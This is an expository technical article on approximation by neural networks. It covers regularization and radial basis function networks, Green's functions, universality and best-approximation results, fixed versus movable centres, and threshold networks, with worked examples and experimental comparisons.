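$$\hat PPf(x)=\frac1\lambda\sum_i\big(y_i-f(x_i)\big)\,\delta(x-x_i),$$

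where $\delta$ is a spike of total mass 1 at the origin. Now let $G(x,x_i)$ be the response to a single spike, that is, the solution of $\hat PPG=\delta(x-x_i)$. Mathematicians call it the Green's function of $\hat PP$. The equation is linear, so the responses add up:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}c_i\,G(x,x_i),\qquad c_i=\frac{y_i-f(x_i)}{\lambda}.$$

This is a network with one hidden unit per data point, and each output weight is the remaining error at that point divided by $\lambda$. Since $f$ appears on both sides, the weights are not yet known. Setting $x$ equal to each data point in turn gives $N$ linear equations for them,

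$$(G+\lambda I)\,c=y,$$

where $G$ now stands for the table of all values $G(x_j,x_i)$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. Some penalties ignore certain functions. A penalty on the second derivative, for example, does not notice straight lines, and the solution then needs an extra linear term.

### Green's functions and kernels

With one input and the penalty $\int (f^2+f'^2)\,dx$, the operator $\hat PP$ turns $f$ into $f-f''$, and $G=\tfrac12e^{-|x-x_i|}$, a peak with a kink at the data point. Penalties on higher derivatives smooth out the kink. If the penalty includes the square of every derivative, with weight $\sigma^{2m}/(m!\,2^m)$ for the $m$-th, then $G$ is a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. For the Gaussian $\exp(-(x-x_i)^2)$, these weights are 1, 1/4, 1/32, 1/384, ..., apart from a common factor. The weights shrink fast, but the penalty on rapid oscillations is still severe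 because their derivatives are so large. The penalty on a wave $\cos(sx)$ is $e^{s^2/4}$ times that on a very slow wave of the same height, or about 70 billion times at $s=10$.

If the penalty is invariant under translations and rotations, $G$ depends only on the distance between $x$ and $x_i$, and the result is a radial basis function network with its centres at the data points.

$G$ is symmetric, meaning $G(x,x')=G(x',x)$, and such a function is now usually called a kernel. If $G$ is bump-shaped, $G(x,x')$ measures how similar $x$ and $x'$ are. A kernel is positive definite if $\sum_{i,j}c_ic_jG(x_i,x_j)$ is positive for all distinct points $x_i$ and all weights $c_i$ that are not all zero. This sum is also the roughness penalty of the network with weights $c_i$. If the kernel is positive definite, the equations have exactly one solution, even at $\lambda=0$, where the network passes through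 every data point.

Isaac Schoenberg proved in 1938 that Gaussians are positive definite in any number of dimensions. Charles Micchelli showed in 1986 that the equations at $\lambda=0$ also have a solution for other functions, including the multiquadric $\sqrt{r^2+c^2}$, which grows with the distance $r$ from its centre. People fitting surfaces had used multiquadrics successfully since 1971 without knowing why the equations could always be solved.

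### Three data points

Take the points 0, 1 and 2 with values 0, 1 and 0, and $G=\exp(-(x-x_i)^2)$. Neighbouring points have kernel value $e^{-1}\approx0.368$ and the outer two have $e^{-4}\approx0.018$, so the equations are

$$\begin{pmatrix}1+\lambda&0.368&0.018\\0.368&1+\lambda&0.368\\0.018&0.368&1+\lambda\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}c_1\\c_2\\c_3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\0\end{pmatrix}.$$

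| $\lambda$ | Output weights | Value at 0 and 2 | Value at 1 | Roughness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.49, 1.36, −0.49 | 0 | 1 | 1.36 |
| 0.1 | −0.38, 1.17, −0.38 | 0.04 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 1 | −0.10, 0.54, −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.23 |

The outer weights are negative because the middle bump is still 0.368 high at its neighbours, where the data are zero. Raising $\lambda$ flattens the curve.

The penalty also determines the network's values between and beyond the data points. At $\lambda=0$ the network equals 0.63 at $x=0.5$ and −0.24 at $x=-0.5$. Far from the data it tends to zero, because the penalty includes $f^2$. With the penalty $\int f'^2\,dx$ instead, the solution fits the same three points exactly, but it is the broken line $\tfrac12|x|-|x-1|+\tfrac12|x-2|$, which equals 0.5 at $x=0.5$ and is exactly zero outside the interval from 0 to 2.

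Girosi, Jones and Poggio (1995), in *Regularization Theory and Neural Networks Architectures*, explain $\lambda$ in terms of probability. If the measurements contain Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$, and the prior probability of a function with roughness $\Phi$ is proportional to $e^{-\alpha\Phi}$, then the most probable function given the data is the minimizer of $H$ with $\lambda=2\alpha s^2$.

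### Two proofs of universality, and a gap

These networks would be of little use if they could not approximate most functions. Girosi and Poggio gave two proofs that they can. The proof for Gaussians rests on the fact that the product of two Gaussians is another Gaussian:

$$e^{-\|x-t_1\|^2/\sigma_1^2}\;e^{-\|x-t_2\|^2/\sigma_2^2}=c\,e^{-\|x-t_3\|^2/\sigma_3^2}.$$

Here $t_3$ lies on the line between the two centres, $1/\sigma_3^2=1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2$, and $c=\exp(-\|t_1-t_2\|^2/(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2))$. (The memo misprints the denominator in $c$.) For example, $e^{-x^2}e^{-(x-2)^2}=e^{-2}\,e^{-2(x-1)^2}$. The product of two weighted sums of Gaussians is therefore another weighted sum of Gaussians. The Stone–Weierstrass theorem also requires that the family contain the constant 1 and that, for any two points, some member take different values at them. The memo treats the constant as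 a Gaussian of infinite width. A very wide Gaussian is enough, since one of width 1,000 stays within a millionth of 1 on the interval from 0 to 1. Hartman, Keeler and Kowalski (1990) proved the same result independently in *Layered Neural Networks with Gaussian Hidden Units as Universal Approximations*.

This proof needs hidden units of many different widths, because the product of two equal Gaussians is narrower than either. The regularization network uses a single $G$ for all its units, so Girosi and Poggio added a proof for general Green's functions. It replaces the target by a very smooth function $\varphi$ that is close to it and vanishes outside a bounded region. By the definition of $G$ and integration by parts,

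$$\varphi(x)=\int G(x,z)\,\psi(z)\,dz,\qquad \psi=\hat PP\varphi .$$

A sum over a grid of points $z_k$ with spacing $\Delta$ approximates this integral in $d$ dimensions:

$$\varphi(x)\approx\Delta^d\sum_k\psi(z_k)\,G(x,z_k).$$

The sum is a network with one centre at each grid point, and the error tends to zero as the grid becomes finer. For the kernel $\tfrac12e^{-|x-z|}$, the unit at $z_k$ has output weight $\Delta\,(\varphi(z_k)-\varphi''(z_k))$.

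This argument does not apply to the Gaussian, although Girosi and Poggio counted it among the kernels covered. The Gaussian's operator has infinitely many derivatives, and the function $\psi$ that the proof needs does not exist. If $G$ is Gaussian and $\psi$ vanishes outside a bounded region, the integral $\int G(x,z)\psi(z)\,dz$ is given everywhere by a single power series. Such a function cannot vanish outside a bounded region unless it is zero everywhere, so it cannot equal $\varphi$.

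The conclusion is still true for Gaussians of equal width. Park and Sandberg (1991), in *Universal Approximation Using Radial-Basis-Function Networks*, proved universality for networks in which all units share one width. For a target $f$ of one variable the idea is to blur it slightly with a narrow bump and then replace the integral by a sum:

$$f(x)\approx\frac{\Delta}{s\sqrt\pi}\sum_k f(z_k)\,e^{-(x-z_k)^2/s^2}.$$

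The output weights are values of the target times a constant. As the tolerance shrinks, the width $s$ has to shrink too, and the grid spacing $\Delta$ has to shrink faster than $s$.

Gaussians of a single fixed width are enough to approximate any function in $L^2(\mathbb{R})$ arbitrarily closely. Lecture slides from FAU in Erlangen give a short proof similar to Cybenko's. If a function's integral against every shifted copy of the Gaussian is zero, then the product of its Fourier transform and the Gaussian's is zero at every frequency. The Gaussian's transform is never zero, so the function must be zero.

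The radial function need not be bump-shaped either. *Relaxed conditions for universal approximation by radial basis function neural networks* (Marrero, 2025) reports that almost any radial function gives universal approximation if the widths may vary and the function is not a polynomial in the inputs. The distance $r$ therefore works, but $r^2$ does not.

All these results let the number of centres grow. Ismayilova and Ismayilov (2023), in *On the universal approximation property of radial basis function neural networks*, prove that networks with any fixed, finite set of centres are not universal on any region of the plane or a higher-dimensional space that contains a small square or cube. This holds even if each centre may have unlimited hidden units $g(\|x-c\|-\nu)$ with arbitrary shifts $\nu$. For example, suppose that the only centres are $(0,0)$ and $(4,0)$. Each centre is equally far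 from the points $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$, so every such network has the same value at both points. If the target is the second coordinate, which is 1 at one point and −1 at the other, the uniform error is at least 1 whatever the network's size.

### Why the best approximation exists

Fix $m$ hidden units $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m$ and let $T_m$ be the set of all sums $\sum c_i\phi_i$. By Proposition 4.2 of the memo, $T_m$ has the best-approximation property. The proof extends the earlier argument for a straight line to a linear space of at most $m$ dimensions. The zero network has error $\|f\|$ for a target $f$, so only networks with error at most $\|f\|$ can be the closest. These networks form a closed and bounded set, which is compact because the space is finite-dimensional, so one of them attains the smallest error. The argument works for both uniform error and $L^p$ error.

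Because the centres are fixed and can't move closer together, there is a limit to how large the weights can get for a function of a given size. They can still be large. Two Gaussians of the kind above, with centres 0.01 apart, need nearly cancelling weights of about ±5,000 to produce the values 0 and 1 at their centres. A positive $\lambda$ lowers the weights. With $\lambda=0.01$, fitting the same two values gives weights of about ±50. Large regularization networks still run into numerical trouble, because many close centres make the equations nearly singular. In 1989 the amount of computing was also an obstacle. It grows with the cube of the number of data points, and Poggio and Girosi considered it a formidable task to handle 3,000 points, a normal number for stereo vision.

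Regularization does not generally return the closest network. For example, the three values 0, 1 and 0 could come from the function $(1-\cos\pi x)/2$. The network that passes through the three points has a root-mean-square error of about 0.099 on the interval from 0 to 2. The best network with the same three hidden units has weights of about −0.64, 1.43 and −0.64 and an error of about 0.043, but finding it requires knowing the whole target function rather than three of its values.

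### When it is unique

Proposition 4.3 adds uniqueness, provided that the norm is strictly convex, which means that the midpoint of two different functions of norm 1 always has norm less than 1. This is true of the $L^p$ norms with $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity. Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are two different best approximations to $f$, both at distance $D$. Their midpoint is in $T_m$, because $T_m$ is a linear space. In $L^2$ one can calculate its distance exactly:

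$$\Big\|f-\frac{a+b}2\Big\|^2=D^2-\frac14\|a-b\|^2 .$$

This is less than $D^2$, so the midpoint would be closer to $f$ than the two best approximations, which is impossible. For other values of $p$, strict convexity gives the same contradiction without an exact formula. This argument would not work for sigmoid networks of a fixed size, even if they had best approximations, because the midpoint of two such networks can fall outside the set.

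The memo's abstract states existence and uniqueness without naming a norm, but uniqueness can fail in uniform error. One example has two Gaussian units centred at $(-1,0)$ and $(1,0)$ and the target $x_2(1-|x_1|)$ on the square where both coordinates run from −1 to 1. The target is 1 at $(0,1)$ and −1 at $(0,-1)$. Both points are equally far from each centre, so every network has the same value at both and its error is at least 1. The zero network attains this error. So does every network with weights $w$ and $-w$, as long as $|w|$ is at most about 0.68. Such a network is zero on the line $x_1=0$, where the target reaches its extremes, and elsewhere its values are too small to push the error above 1. In $L^2$ the zero network is the only best approximation. Theorems of Alfréd Haar and John Mairhuber imply that, on a region of the plane or of a higher-dimensional space, every fixed set of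 two or more linearly independent units has targets with several best uniform approximations. With a single input, Gaussians of equal width do give uniqueness.

For $L^2$ error, the weights of the best approximation solve $m$ linear equations with coefficients $\int\phi_i\phi_j\,dx$ and right-hand sides $\int f\phi_i\,dx$. The best approximation depends linearly on $f$, and changing $f$ changes it by at most the same amount. The selection is therefore continuous, with none of the jumps that occur with the circle.

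### Fixed and adjustable hidden units

The proof of Proposition 4.2 does not depend on the units being radial or coming from regularization. Girosi and Poggio note that the same result holds for weighted sums of any finite set of fixed functions. Polynomials up to a given degree therefore have the best-approximation property, as do weighted sums of a fixed, finite set of sine waves.

Sigmoid networks with fixed input weights and offsets also have the best-approximation property. If the two units that approximated the bump $\sigma'(x)$ keep their offsets at 0.05 and −0.05, a best pair of output weights exists, but the error can no longer approach zero. Conversely, Girosi and Poggio concede that radial basis function networks lose the property when their centres can vary.

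The memo compares sigmoid networks with adjustable hidden units against radial networks with fixed ones, and its result reflects that difference rather than the shape of the units. It defends the comparison on practical grounds: one can "freeze" the centres at reasonable values, such as a subset of the data points, "whereas this is impossible in the backpropagation case", that is, for sigmoid networks trained in the usual way. The data do suggest where to put a centre, since it is a point in the input space, but not how to choose the direction and offset of a sigmoid. Still, "impossible" is too strong, because in 2006 Guang-Bin Huang, Lei Chen and Chee-Kheong Siew proved that networks can be universal approximators even if one draws the hidden units at random and trains only the output weights.

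The memo also states that sigmoid networks cannot come from any regularization principle. Girosi and colleagues give the reason, which is that $G$ must be symmetric, and a sigmoid is not the same to the left and right of its centre. Freezing the hidden units removes this obstacle too. Suppose one trains only the output weights $c_j$ of frozen sigmoid units $\sigma_j$ and adds $\lambda\sum_jc_j^2$ to the squared error on the data. Some matrix algebra shows that the trained network equals

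$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}a_i\,K(x,x_i),\qquad K(x,x')=\sum_j\sigma_j(x)\,\sigma_j(x'),\qquad (K+\lambda I)\,a=y .$$

These are the equations of a regularization network with a symmetric kernel built from sigmoids. Certain very wide networks behave like regularization networks even when all their weights are trainable.

*Nonlinearity as Rank* (Ouyang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses layers of Gaussians with fixed centres to adapt large language models to new tasks. It builds on LoRA, a standard method that freezes the model's weights and trains a small correction to them. Ouyang and colleagues generate that correction with Gaussians centred on a fixed grid from −3 to 3. On mathematics problems with LLaMA-3-8B, their version averaged 70.2% accuracy with 0.98 million trainable parameters, against 67.3% with 4.72 million for LoRA. Training also adjusts the inputs to the Gaussians, so only part of the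 scheme is a fixed basis.

### Other penalties, other networks

In the 1995 article Girosi and colleagues widened the class by changing the penalty. They wrote it in terms of frequencies,

$$\Phi[f]=\int\frac{|\tilde f(s)|^2}{\tilde G(s)}\,ds,$$

where $\tilde f(s)$ is the strength of the wave of frequency $s$ in $f$. The function $\tilde G$ falls to zero at high frequencies, so dividing by it makes rapid oscillation expensive. The solution is again a sum of copies of one function, $G(x-x_i)$, and that function is the Fourier transform of $\tilde G$.

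If $\tilde G$ depends only on the size of $s$, the units are radial. If it is a product of one factor per input, so is $G$; an example is $e^{-|x_1|-|x_2|}$, which is easy to compute in hardware. The article also derives additive networks, which are sums of one-variable functions $f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots$, by assuming that the target has this form and penalizing the roughness of each part separately. If such a network also learns which combinations $w\cdot x$ of the inputs to use, its units become $G(w\cdot x-t)$. These are like the hidden units of a sigmoid network, but with a Gaussian or another symmetric function in place of the sigmoid. Girosi and colleagues call the whole family generalized regularization networks. Networks in this family that learn their directions or centres do not have a fixed basis.

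They tested five networks on two target functions of two variables. One is additive, $\sin(2\pi x)+4(y-0.5)^2$. The other is a Gabor function, $e^{-x^2-y^2}\cos(0.75\pi(x+y))$, which is a wave under a bell-shaped envelope. Each network learned from 20 random points. The networks with fixed units had their centres at those points and got their weights from the linear equations. The table gives the $L^2$ errors on 10,000 new points.

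| Hidden units | Fixed or adjustable | Additive target | Gabor target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round Gaussians | fixed | 0.0117 | 0.0038 |
| Elongated Gaussians | fixed | 0.0016 | 0.34 |
| Additive Gaussians | fixed | 0.000007 | 68 |
| Gaussians of $w\cdot x$ | adjustable | 0.0014 | 0.034 |
| Sigmoids of $w\cdot x$ | adjustable | 0.027 | 0.19 |

The fixed basis that suited the target did better both times, by a factor of about 200 on the additive target and about 9 on the Gabor function. The additive network, whose basis did not suit the Gabor function, passed almost exactly through the 20 training points but was far off between them. No additive function can match this target, because the values of an additive function at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ have the same sum as those at $(0,1)$ and $(1,0)$. For the Gabor function the two sums are 1 and about −0.52, so every additive function is off by at least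 0.38 at one of the four points. A best approximation from the additive set still exists.

Girosi and colleagues concluded that the differences between the architectures are "relatively minor" and correspond to different assumptions about smoothness. The second point is right, but in their table the wrong assumption increases the error far more than the choice between fixed and adjustable units does. The test used two targets and 20 training points, so it illustrates the differences more than it ranks the architectures. The adjustable Gaussians were never the best, but they never failed badly, as one would hope from units that can adapt to the target.

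### Three open questions

Girosi and Poggio ended with three questions that their propositions do not settle. The first is which algorithm finds the best approximation. For fixed units and $L^2$ error, solving the linear equations gives the best approximation if the target's integrals are known, but it doesn't help to choose the units.

They also asked for error bounds that can be stated in advance from only a general property of the target, such as its smoothness. The additive network shows that the existence of a best approximation does not give such a bound. Finally, they asked how large the best approximation must be to reach a given accuracy. For a regularization network, the answer also determines how many examples are needed, since the network has one hidden unit for each. Keeping the units fixed is a disadvantage here, because many targets need far more fixed units than adjustable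 ones.

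## Radial basis function networks with movable centres

A regularization network has one hidden unit for every data point, and a thousand noisy measurements of a gentle curve hardly call for a thousand bumps. Poggio and Girosi therefore proposed using $n$ bumps, with $n$ much smaller than the number of data points $N$, and letting the data decide where the centres $t_j$ go:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}c_j\,G(\|x-t_j\|).$$

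A radial basis function network with movable centres has been called a generalized radial basis function (GRBF) network. With $d$ inputs, each unit has $d+1$ adjustable numbers: its output weight and the $d$ coordinates of its centre.

### Fitting the centres and the distance

For any given centres, the output weights still come from linear equations. Minimizing the same sum of misfit and roughness as before gives

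$$(A^{T}A+\lambda B)\,c=A^{T}y,$$

where the table $A$ holds the values of the $n$ bumps at the $N$ data points and $B$ holds their values at one another's centres. With 3,000 points and 100 centres, setting up and solving these equations takes about 30 million multiplications. The full regularization network takes billions.

The output depends nonlinearly on the centres, so the usual method for fitting them is gradient descent. Platt (1991), in *A Resource-Allocating Network for Function Interpolation*, explains that each step moves a unit's centre towards a data point if a larger contribution from the unit would reduce the error there, and away from it if a larger contribution would increase the error. The size of the movement is proportional to the height of the unit's bump at the data point, so distant points have almost no influence.

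Poggio and Girosi's most general version, HyperBF, also learns how to measure distance. It replaces $\|x-t\|^2$ with

$$\|x-t\|_W^2=(x-t)^{T}W^{T}W\,(x-t),$$

where $W$ is a matrix fitted to the data. Suppose the target depends on only one of two inputs. Ten round bumps per side would fill the unit square with 100 units, although ten are enough if $W$ ignores the irrelevant input, because each bump then becomes a ridge running right across the square. A diagonal $W$ gives every input its own width. Han, Ji and Qi (2026), in *Learning the Brownian Motion in Machine Learning for Parametric Parabolic PDEs*, describe Gaussians of this kind as a standard extension and include them among the function approximators for an equation solver.

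### Two centres merge

Once the centres can move, the best-approximation property is lost, for much the same reason as with two merging sigmoids. Put two Gaussians at $\delta/2$ and $-\delta/2$ and give them the weights $1/\delta$ and $-1/\delta$:

$$\frac{e^{-(x-\delta/2)^2}-e^{-(x+\delta/2)^2}}{\delta}\;\to\;2x\,e^{-x^2}\quad\text{as }\delta\to0.$$

The limit is, up to sign, the derivative of a Gaussian, with a trough on the left and a peak of height 0.86 on the right. The uniform error is about $0.16\,\delta^2$, which is 0.0016 for weights of ±10 and 0.000016 for weights of ±100.

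Girosi and Poggio stated that the set of such networks is not closed, "by the same arguments" as for sigmoids, but didn't write the proof out. Zuazua (2026), in *The Coercivity Gap in Neural PDE Solvers*, gives a short one for Gaussians of equal width. Suppose that $G'$ were a finite sum of shifted Gaussians $c_jG(x-t_j)$. In terms of frequencies $s$, taking the derivative multiplies the Fourier transform of $G$ by $is$, and shifting by $t_j$ multiplies it by $e^{-it_js}$. The transform of a Gaussian is never zero, so one can divide by it, which leaves

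$$is=\sum_j c_j\,e^{-it_js}\quad\text{for all } s.$$

The absolute value of the right-hand side is at most the sum of the $|c_j|$, while the left-hand side grows without bound, so no such sum exists for any number of units. The same holds on a bounded interval, because two functions of this kind that agree on an interval agree on the whole line.

If the widths can vary as well, a best approximation can fail to exist even with a single unit. A Gaussian of width $s$ with centre $s^2/2$ and output weight $e^{s^2/4}$ equals $e^{x-x^2/s^2}$, which tends to $e^x$ on any bounded interval as $s$ grows. At $s=10$, the maximum error on the interval from 0 to 1 is 0.027 and the output weight is 72 billion.

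The derivative of a Gaussian is not the only target without a best approximation. To approximate $e^{-x^2}\sin x$, we can use two Gaussians at $h$ and $-h$ with opposite weights, which add up to a multiple of $e^{-x^2}\sinh(2hx)$. The hyperbolic sine bends upwards from a straight line and the sine bends downwards, so the error shrinks as $h$ decreases and the hyperbolic sine gets closer to straight. With the best output weights, the $L^2$ error is 20% of the target's norm at $h=0.5$ and 10.6% at $h=0.1$, and it approaches 10.2% as the centres merge but never reaches it. If a slow enough wave replaces $\sin x$, no pair of Gaussians of this width, symmetric or not, is a best approximation. This remains true when the target changes slightly, so there is a whole region of targets without a best approximation.

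### Splines with free knots

Girosi and Poggio compare GRBF networks to an older method with the same defect. A cubic spline is a curve made of cubic pieces that join smoothly at points called knots, with continuous first and second derivatives. One can write it as a sum of terms $|x-t_j|^3$ plus a straight line, which makes it a radial basis function network with its centres at the knots. Fixed knots give a linear space. Free knots, which can move to where the target changes fastest, can also merge:

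$$\frac{|x+\delta/2|^3-|x-\delta/2|^3}{\delta}\;\to\;3x\,|x|.$$

The second derivative of the limit jumps from −6 to 6 at $x=0$, which cannot happen in a cubic spline with separate knots. The limit has a double knot there, meaning that two knots coincide and the curve is less smooth.

### Adding the limits, or freezing the centres

Girosi and Poggio suggest two ways to restore the best-approximation property. The one they found more interesting is to add the missing limits, that is, derivatives of $G$ with respect to its parameters. For Gaussians of equal width and a single input, this is a solved problem in disguise, since

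$$e^{-(x-t)^2}=e^{-x^2}\,e^{-t^2}\,e^{2tx}.$$

A sum of Gaussians $e^{-(x-t)^2}$ with movable centres $t$ is $e^{-x^2}$ times a sum of exponentials, and approximation theorists had already completed the sets of such sums by adding their limits. For two units, the completed set contains all functions $(a+bx)\,e^{-(x-t)^2}$ as well as the sums of two Gaussians. When more centres merge at one point, the polynomial multiplying the Gaussian can have a higher degree.

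With many inputs, there are many possible limits. Zuazua shows that, for $d$ inputs, $\binom{L+d}{d}$ merging Gaussians can approximate any combination of the derivatives of $G$ up to order $L$, with weights that may grow like $h^{-L}$ as the distance $h$ between the centres shrinks. For ten inputs and derivatives up to second order, that is 66 units. A completed network would need a way to detect when its units have merged and to determine which derivative should replace them.

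The other remedy is to choose the centres first and then keep them fixed. The functions the network can represent then form a linear space, so the fixed-centre proof applies, and Girosi and Poggio say that the scheme as a whole has "almost the best approximation property". They suggest choosing the centres by K-means clustering, which starts with $n$ provisional centres, assigns each data point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. With two centres and the inputs 0, 0.1, 0.2, 5 and 5.2, it returns 0.1 and 5.1.

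K-means places the centres using only the inputs, not the values to be learned. If the target is flat where data are plentiful and wiggly where they are scarce, most of the centres end up in the flat part. Solving the linear equations then gives the best network for those centres, but it may still approximate the target poorly.

### Moody and Darken's experiments

In 1988 and 1989, John Moody and Christian Darken used K-means to place the centres. They set the width of each Gaussian from the distances between neighbouring centres, or chose a single width for all, and used the target outputs only to fit the output weights. One of their tasks was to recognize ten English vowels from two frequencies in the recording. Nowlan reports results for this task in *Maximum Likelihood Competitive Learning*, with 338 training examples and 333 test examples. The network got 73.3% right with 20 units and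 82.0% with 100. A sigmoid network with all its weights trained reached 80.2%, and the simple method of comparing each sound with the most similar training examples also reached 82.0%.

The other task was to predict a chaotic time series from the Mackey–Glass equation, in which each value depends on the one before it and on the value 17 steps earlier. Moody and Darken's network matched the accuracy of a sigmoid network with much less computing time. However, it needed ten times as many examples, according to Wettschereck and Dietterich's *Improving the Performance of Radial Basis Function Networks by Learning Center Locations*.

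Platt later measured how much moving the centres helps on the same equation. The networks were trained on 500 examples to predict the series 85 steps ahead from four past values. With 100 units at centres chosen by K-means, the error was 0.54, on a scale where always predicting the average gives 1. Adjusting the centres by gradient descent lowered the error to 0.20.

Nowlan improved the clustering without using the class labels. Standard K-means assigns each data point entirely to one centre. Nowlan instead divided each point among all the centres in proportion to how probable it was under each one. This raised accuracy on the vowel task from 75.1% to 82.6% with 20 units and from 82.6% to 87.1% with 100. A network with 150 such units classified 94.0% of handwritten digits correctly, compared with 94.5% for a specialized sigmoid network. The digits occupy only a small part of the 256-dimensional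 input space, and clustering places the centres there.

### When the answers move the centres

Wettschereck and Dietterich compared choices of which parameters to learn using NETtalk, a task in which a network has to pronounce English words letter by letter. The input is a window of seven letters, coded as 203 zeros and ones. They trained each variant on 800 words and tested it on 200 others.

| What the network learned from the answers, besides output weights | Letters correct |
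|---|---|
| Nothing (K-means centres) | 57.7% |
| A width for each unit | 57.4% |
| A weight for each input in the distance | 62.4% |
| Centres | 72.2% |
| Centres and widths | 67.5% |
| Distance weights first, then centres | 62.8% |

Learning the centres helped far more than learning the distance. Trained on 1,000 words and tested on 1,000 new ones, the network with learned centres got 73.8% of letters right, compared with 57.0% for K-means centres and 70.6% for a sigmoid network.

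Every network in the last two rows could have represented the same function as the one with learned centres alone, so their lower scores come from training, where gradient descent got stuck in local minima. Wettschereck and Dietterich suspect that learned centres and learned distance weights serve the same purpose. The learned centres differed mainly in the middle letter of the window, the one to be pronounced, which also had the largest learned distance weights.

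Moving the centres took about as much computing time as training a sigmoid network, so it lost the speed advantage of K-means. On NETtalk, good centres mattered much more than the guarantee of a best approximation for fixed centres.

### Sigmoid weights as centres

The line between the two kinds of network is less sharp than it looks. Maruyama, Girosi and Poggio (1992), in *A Connection between GRBF and MLP*, show that if all inputs have length 1, every sigmoid unit is a radial unit. For such inputs, $\|x-t\|^2=1+\|t\|^2-2\,x\cdot t$, so the weighted sum $w\cdot x$ depends only on the distance from $x$ to a centre:

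$$\sigma(w\cdot x+\theta)=\frac{1}{1+C\,e^{\frac12\|w\|\,\|x-t\|^2}},\qquad t=\frac{w}{\|w\|},\quad C=e^{-(\theta+\|w\|)}.$$

If $C$ is large, the 1 in the denominator is negligible and the unit is nearly a Gaussian of height $1/C$. For $\|w\|=2$ and $\theta=-9$, $C$ is about 1,100 and the relative error is below 0.1%. A Gaussian of height 1 then needs an output weight of about 1,100, and greater accuracy needs a larger one. So even on the sphere, a sigmoid network approaches a Gaussian only as its weights grow without bound.

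If $C$ is small, the unit is a plateau with a soft edge, and a single Gaussian matches it poorly. Maruyama and colleagues found values of $C$ as low as 0.00001 in sigmoid networks trained on simple curves. On one of these curves, the damped wave $\sin(3\pi x)/(3\pi x)$ with 20 training points, a sigmoid network with 12 adjustable parameters had a largest test error of 1.5% of the wave's height. For a GRBF network with 12 parameters, the error was 28%. Using three centres with two Gaussians of different widths at each, and 18 parameters in total, reduced it to 0.9%.

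NETtalk's input vectors all have the same Euclidean norm, because exactly seven of their 203 entries are 1. Maruyama and colleagues suggest that the network's hidden units may therefore be templates, perhaps close to particular training examples, and that K-means could supply starting weights for sigmoid networks. Other data can be given a common norm by adding one extra input.

### The weights diverge while the function converges

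Zuazua studies merging Gaussians in networks that solve differential equations. For the equation $-u''+u=f$ on the real line, the solution $u$ is the function with the lowest energy

$$J(v)=\frac12\int (v'^2+v^2)\,dx-\int f v\,dx,$$

and a network $v$ with movable centres can search for it by lowering $J$, without any examples of $u$. The energy satisfies

$$J(v)-J(u)=\frac12\int\big((v-u)'^2+(v-u)^2\big)\,dx .$$

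Lowering the energy is thus the same as approximating $u$ in a norm that counts errors in the slope as well as in the value. Zuazua chooses $f$ so that the solution is $G'$, where $G(x)=e^{-x^2/4}/\sqrt{4\pi}$ is a Gaussian. Two units can then bring the energy arbitrarily close to its minimum, but no finite network attains it. As with sigmoids, some parameter must therefore grow without bound as the energy approaches the minimum.

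The function itself is in no trouble. With output weights of ±1 and centres 1 apart, the error is about 5% of the size of $G'$, and with weights of ±16 it is 0.02%. More generally, if a network's energy is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest that its size allows, and $D$ is the distance from $u$ to the set of networks of that size, then

$$\|v-u\|^2\le D^2+2\varepsilon .$$

The bound does not involve the weights. A low energy therefore controls the function but not the parameters that produce it, which Zuazua calls the coercivity gap. Large weights and nearly coincident centres may indicate a problem with the representation, but they are not evidence that the solution is wrong. It is sensible to stop once the error is small enough, or to penalize large weights.

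The error that a penalty introduces can be calculated for the merging pair. If $\lambda$ times the square of the sum of the absolute output weights is added to the energy, the best pair at $\lambda=10^{-6}$ has weights of about ±2 and an error of 1.3%. Reducing $\lambda$ by a factor of a million raises the weights only tenfold and lowers the error a hundredfold.

Zuazua's bound assumes that training reaches an energy close to the lowest possible, but with movable centres it may not, as the networks that got stuck on NETtalk show.

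## Threshold networks: a best approximation exists but cannot be chosen continuously

As two sigmoid or Gaussian units merge, their scaled difference converges to a derivative. For two threshold units on the interval from 0 to 1 whose jumps are a distance $\delta$ apart, the scaled difference is a spike of height $1/\delta$ and width $\delta$. Its root-mean-square size is $1/\sqrt{\delta}$, which is 10 at $\delta=0.01$ and 100 at $\delta=0.0001$, so its distance from any fixed target grows without bound as $\delta$ shrinks.

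Kainen, Kůrková and Vogt (2003), in *Best approximation by linear combinations of characteristic functions of half-spaces*, proved that threshold networks with any fixed number of hidden units and inputs always have a best approximation in $L^p$ error for $1 \le p < \infty$. For example, the best one-unit network for the target $y=x$ on $[0,1]$ in $L^2$ equals 0 up to $x=1/3$ and 2/3 from there on, with an error of about 0.19.

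### Why a closest network exists

A threshold unit equals 1 on one side of a plane and 0 on the other. Multiplying its input weights and offset by the same positive number doesn't change the unit, so we can scale these $d+1$ numbers so that their squares add up to 1. Every unit then corresponds to a point on a sphere, which is compact. Moving the point slightly tilts or shifts the plane slightly, and the unit changes only on the thin sliver between the old and new planes. The threshold units therefore form a compact set in $L^p$. Sigmoid units do not, because increasingly steep ones converge to a threshold unit, which is not a sigmoid unit.

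Now take a sequence of networks with $n$ units whose errors approach the infimum. By compactness, there is a subsequence along which each of the $n$ half-spaces converges to a half-space. The output weights could still grow without bound, so the proof divides the cube into at most $2^n$ regions according to which units are on. On each region the network is constant, and its value $s$ is the sum of the output weights of the units that are on. A region of volume $V$ contributes $|s|^pV$ to the $p$-th power of the network's $L^p$ norm. This norm stays bounded because the networks stay within a bounded distance of the target, so $V$ must shrink to zero wherever $s$ grows without bound.

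On the other regions the constants converge along a further subsequence, and it remains to find finite output weights that produce all the limits at once. For example, suppose two units merge while their weights are $k$ and $1-k$, with $k$ growing. The network equals 1 where both units are on, and the region where only one is on vanishes, so weights of 1 and 0 give the same limit. In general, the constants depend linearly on the $n$ weights, so the set of lists of constants they can produce is closed, and some finite weights produce the limiting list. With the limiting half-spaces, these weights define a network of $n$ units. Its error is no larger than the infimum, since the vanishing regions could only add to the error.

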